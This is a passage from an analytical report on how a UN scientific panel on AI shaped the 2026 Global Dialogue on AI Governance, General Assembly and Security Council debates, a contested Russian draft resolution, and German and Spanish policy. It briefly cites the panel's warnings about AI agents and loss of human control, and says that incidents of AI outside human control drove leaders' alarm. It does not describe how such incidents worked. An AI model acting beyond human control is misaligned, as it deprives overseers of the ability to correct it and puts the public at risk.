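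The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas of emerging agreement that the Dialogue's two co-chairs found. The first is that AI can help development if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks. The second is that reducing unequal access to computing power, data and skills needs sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

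These points agree with the panel's report, but most governments held them before it came out. They had already put capacity first in the consultations, for example. The summary of the four points does not mention AI agents or the loss of human control, which were among the panel's most urgent warnings. Some of the experts in July thought the report had helped the UN look beyond capacity to safety and security, but safety was already on the agenda that the General Assembly had set in 2025, so the report can at most have given it more weight.

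Governments used the report unevenly in their speeches. Of eight consecutive speakers at the ministerial session on 7 July, only the EU's representative mentioned the panel. He said that its findings "have already made a contribution to this dialogue", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The other seven, from Germany, Chad, Thailand, Indonesia, Chile, the Maldives and Rwanda, had had less than a week to read the report, and ministers' staff often write such speeches well in advance.

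Those who did use the report often had an interest in the UN process. Gill repeated the panel's point that governments need to oversee AI systems as they change, not just approve a fixed model once. He said the UN lab in Valencia had found the same, but his office runs the lab and coordinates the panel's secretariat. Global Cities Hub (2026), which speaks for local governments, called the report valuable but complained that it overlooked cities and regions. This was a modest success for the panel, since the organisation took the report seriously enough to ask for a place in the next one.

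Bogantes Zamora's speech also included a misleading citation. She credited the "preliminary scientific assessment" with the finding that 118 countries have no real part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The UN's advisory body had published that number in 2024, before the panel existed, though the panel may have brought it to a new audience.

The panel could also lose this audience. The experts pointed out in July that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027, while the panel's members serve until 2029.

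### New York in September and November

AI was a central subject at the General Assembly in September. Euronews' *Mientras Trump habla de "súper inteligencia" los líderes reunidos en la ONU* (2026) attributed this to incidents outside human control and warnings from inside the industry. The panel had published its brief on AI agents on 21 September, but this timing doesn't show that the panel caused the leaders' alarm. The leaders and the panel were responding to the same events, and many governments would have raised them anyway.

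The Security Council also debated AI that week. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke about the risks, and the United States and China took opposing positions, according to El Plural's *OpenAI y Anthropic, sobre los riesgos de la IA ante la ONU* (2026). Governments could therefore hear about the dangers directly from companies that know far more about their own unreleased models than the panel does. The panel's advantage is that it has no commercial interest in AI, although some of its members' employers do.

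In July the experts had doubted that the Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. A vote in late November supported their doubts. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The United States and the EU had objected to it, and 47 countries abstained, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

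A UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI that concerned support for the panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported 42 abstentions and a Russian diplomat's statement that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without the dictates of certain countries and corporations. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

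Fifty-seven countries voted against the Russian draft, whereas only two had voted against the panel's members in February. Since the EU had praised the panel's work in July, European governments more likely objected to the draft's wording or to Russia's leadership than to the panel itself. Still, the vote shows that states can fight over the panel without disputing anything in its reports. If governments come to associate the panel with one side, its findings will be less useful as a shared starting point.

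### National policy

The panel's influence on national laws is even harder to find. Germany's digital minister told the Geneva Dialogue that his country would set up an institute to test advanced AI systems. The plan fits the panel's concern about companies assessing their own products, but he did not mention the report, and the six days since its release were too few for a government to plan a new institute. In May, Spain cited the Madrid meeting in support of its AI bill, but the panel had not yet published any findings.

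Better evidence of influence would be a draft law that changed after the panel published, with official notes citing the panel's finding as the reason. The deadline for amendments to Spain's bill was 30 June, the day before the panel released its report. Otherwise, the bill might have provided an early example, since Spain's government had hosted the panel and parliament was still considering the text in the summer.
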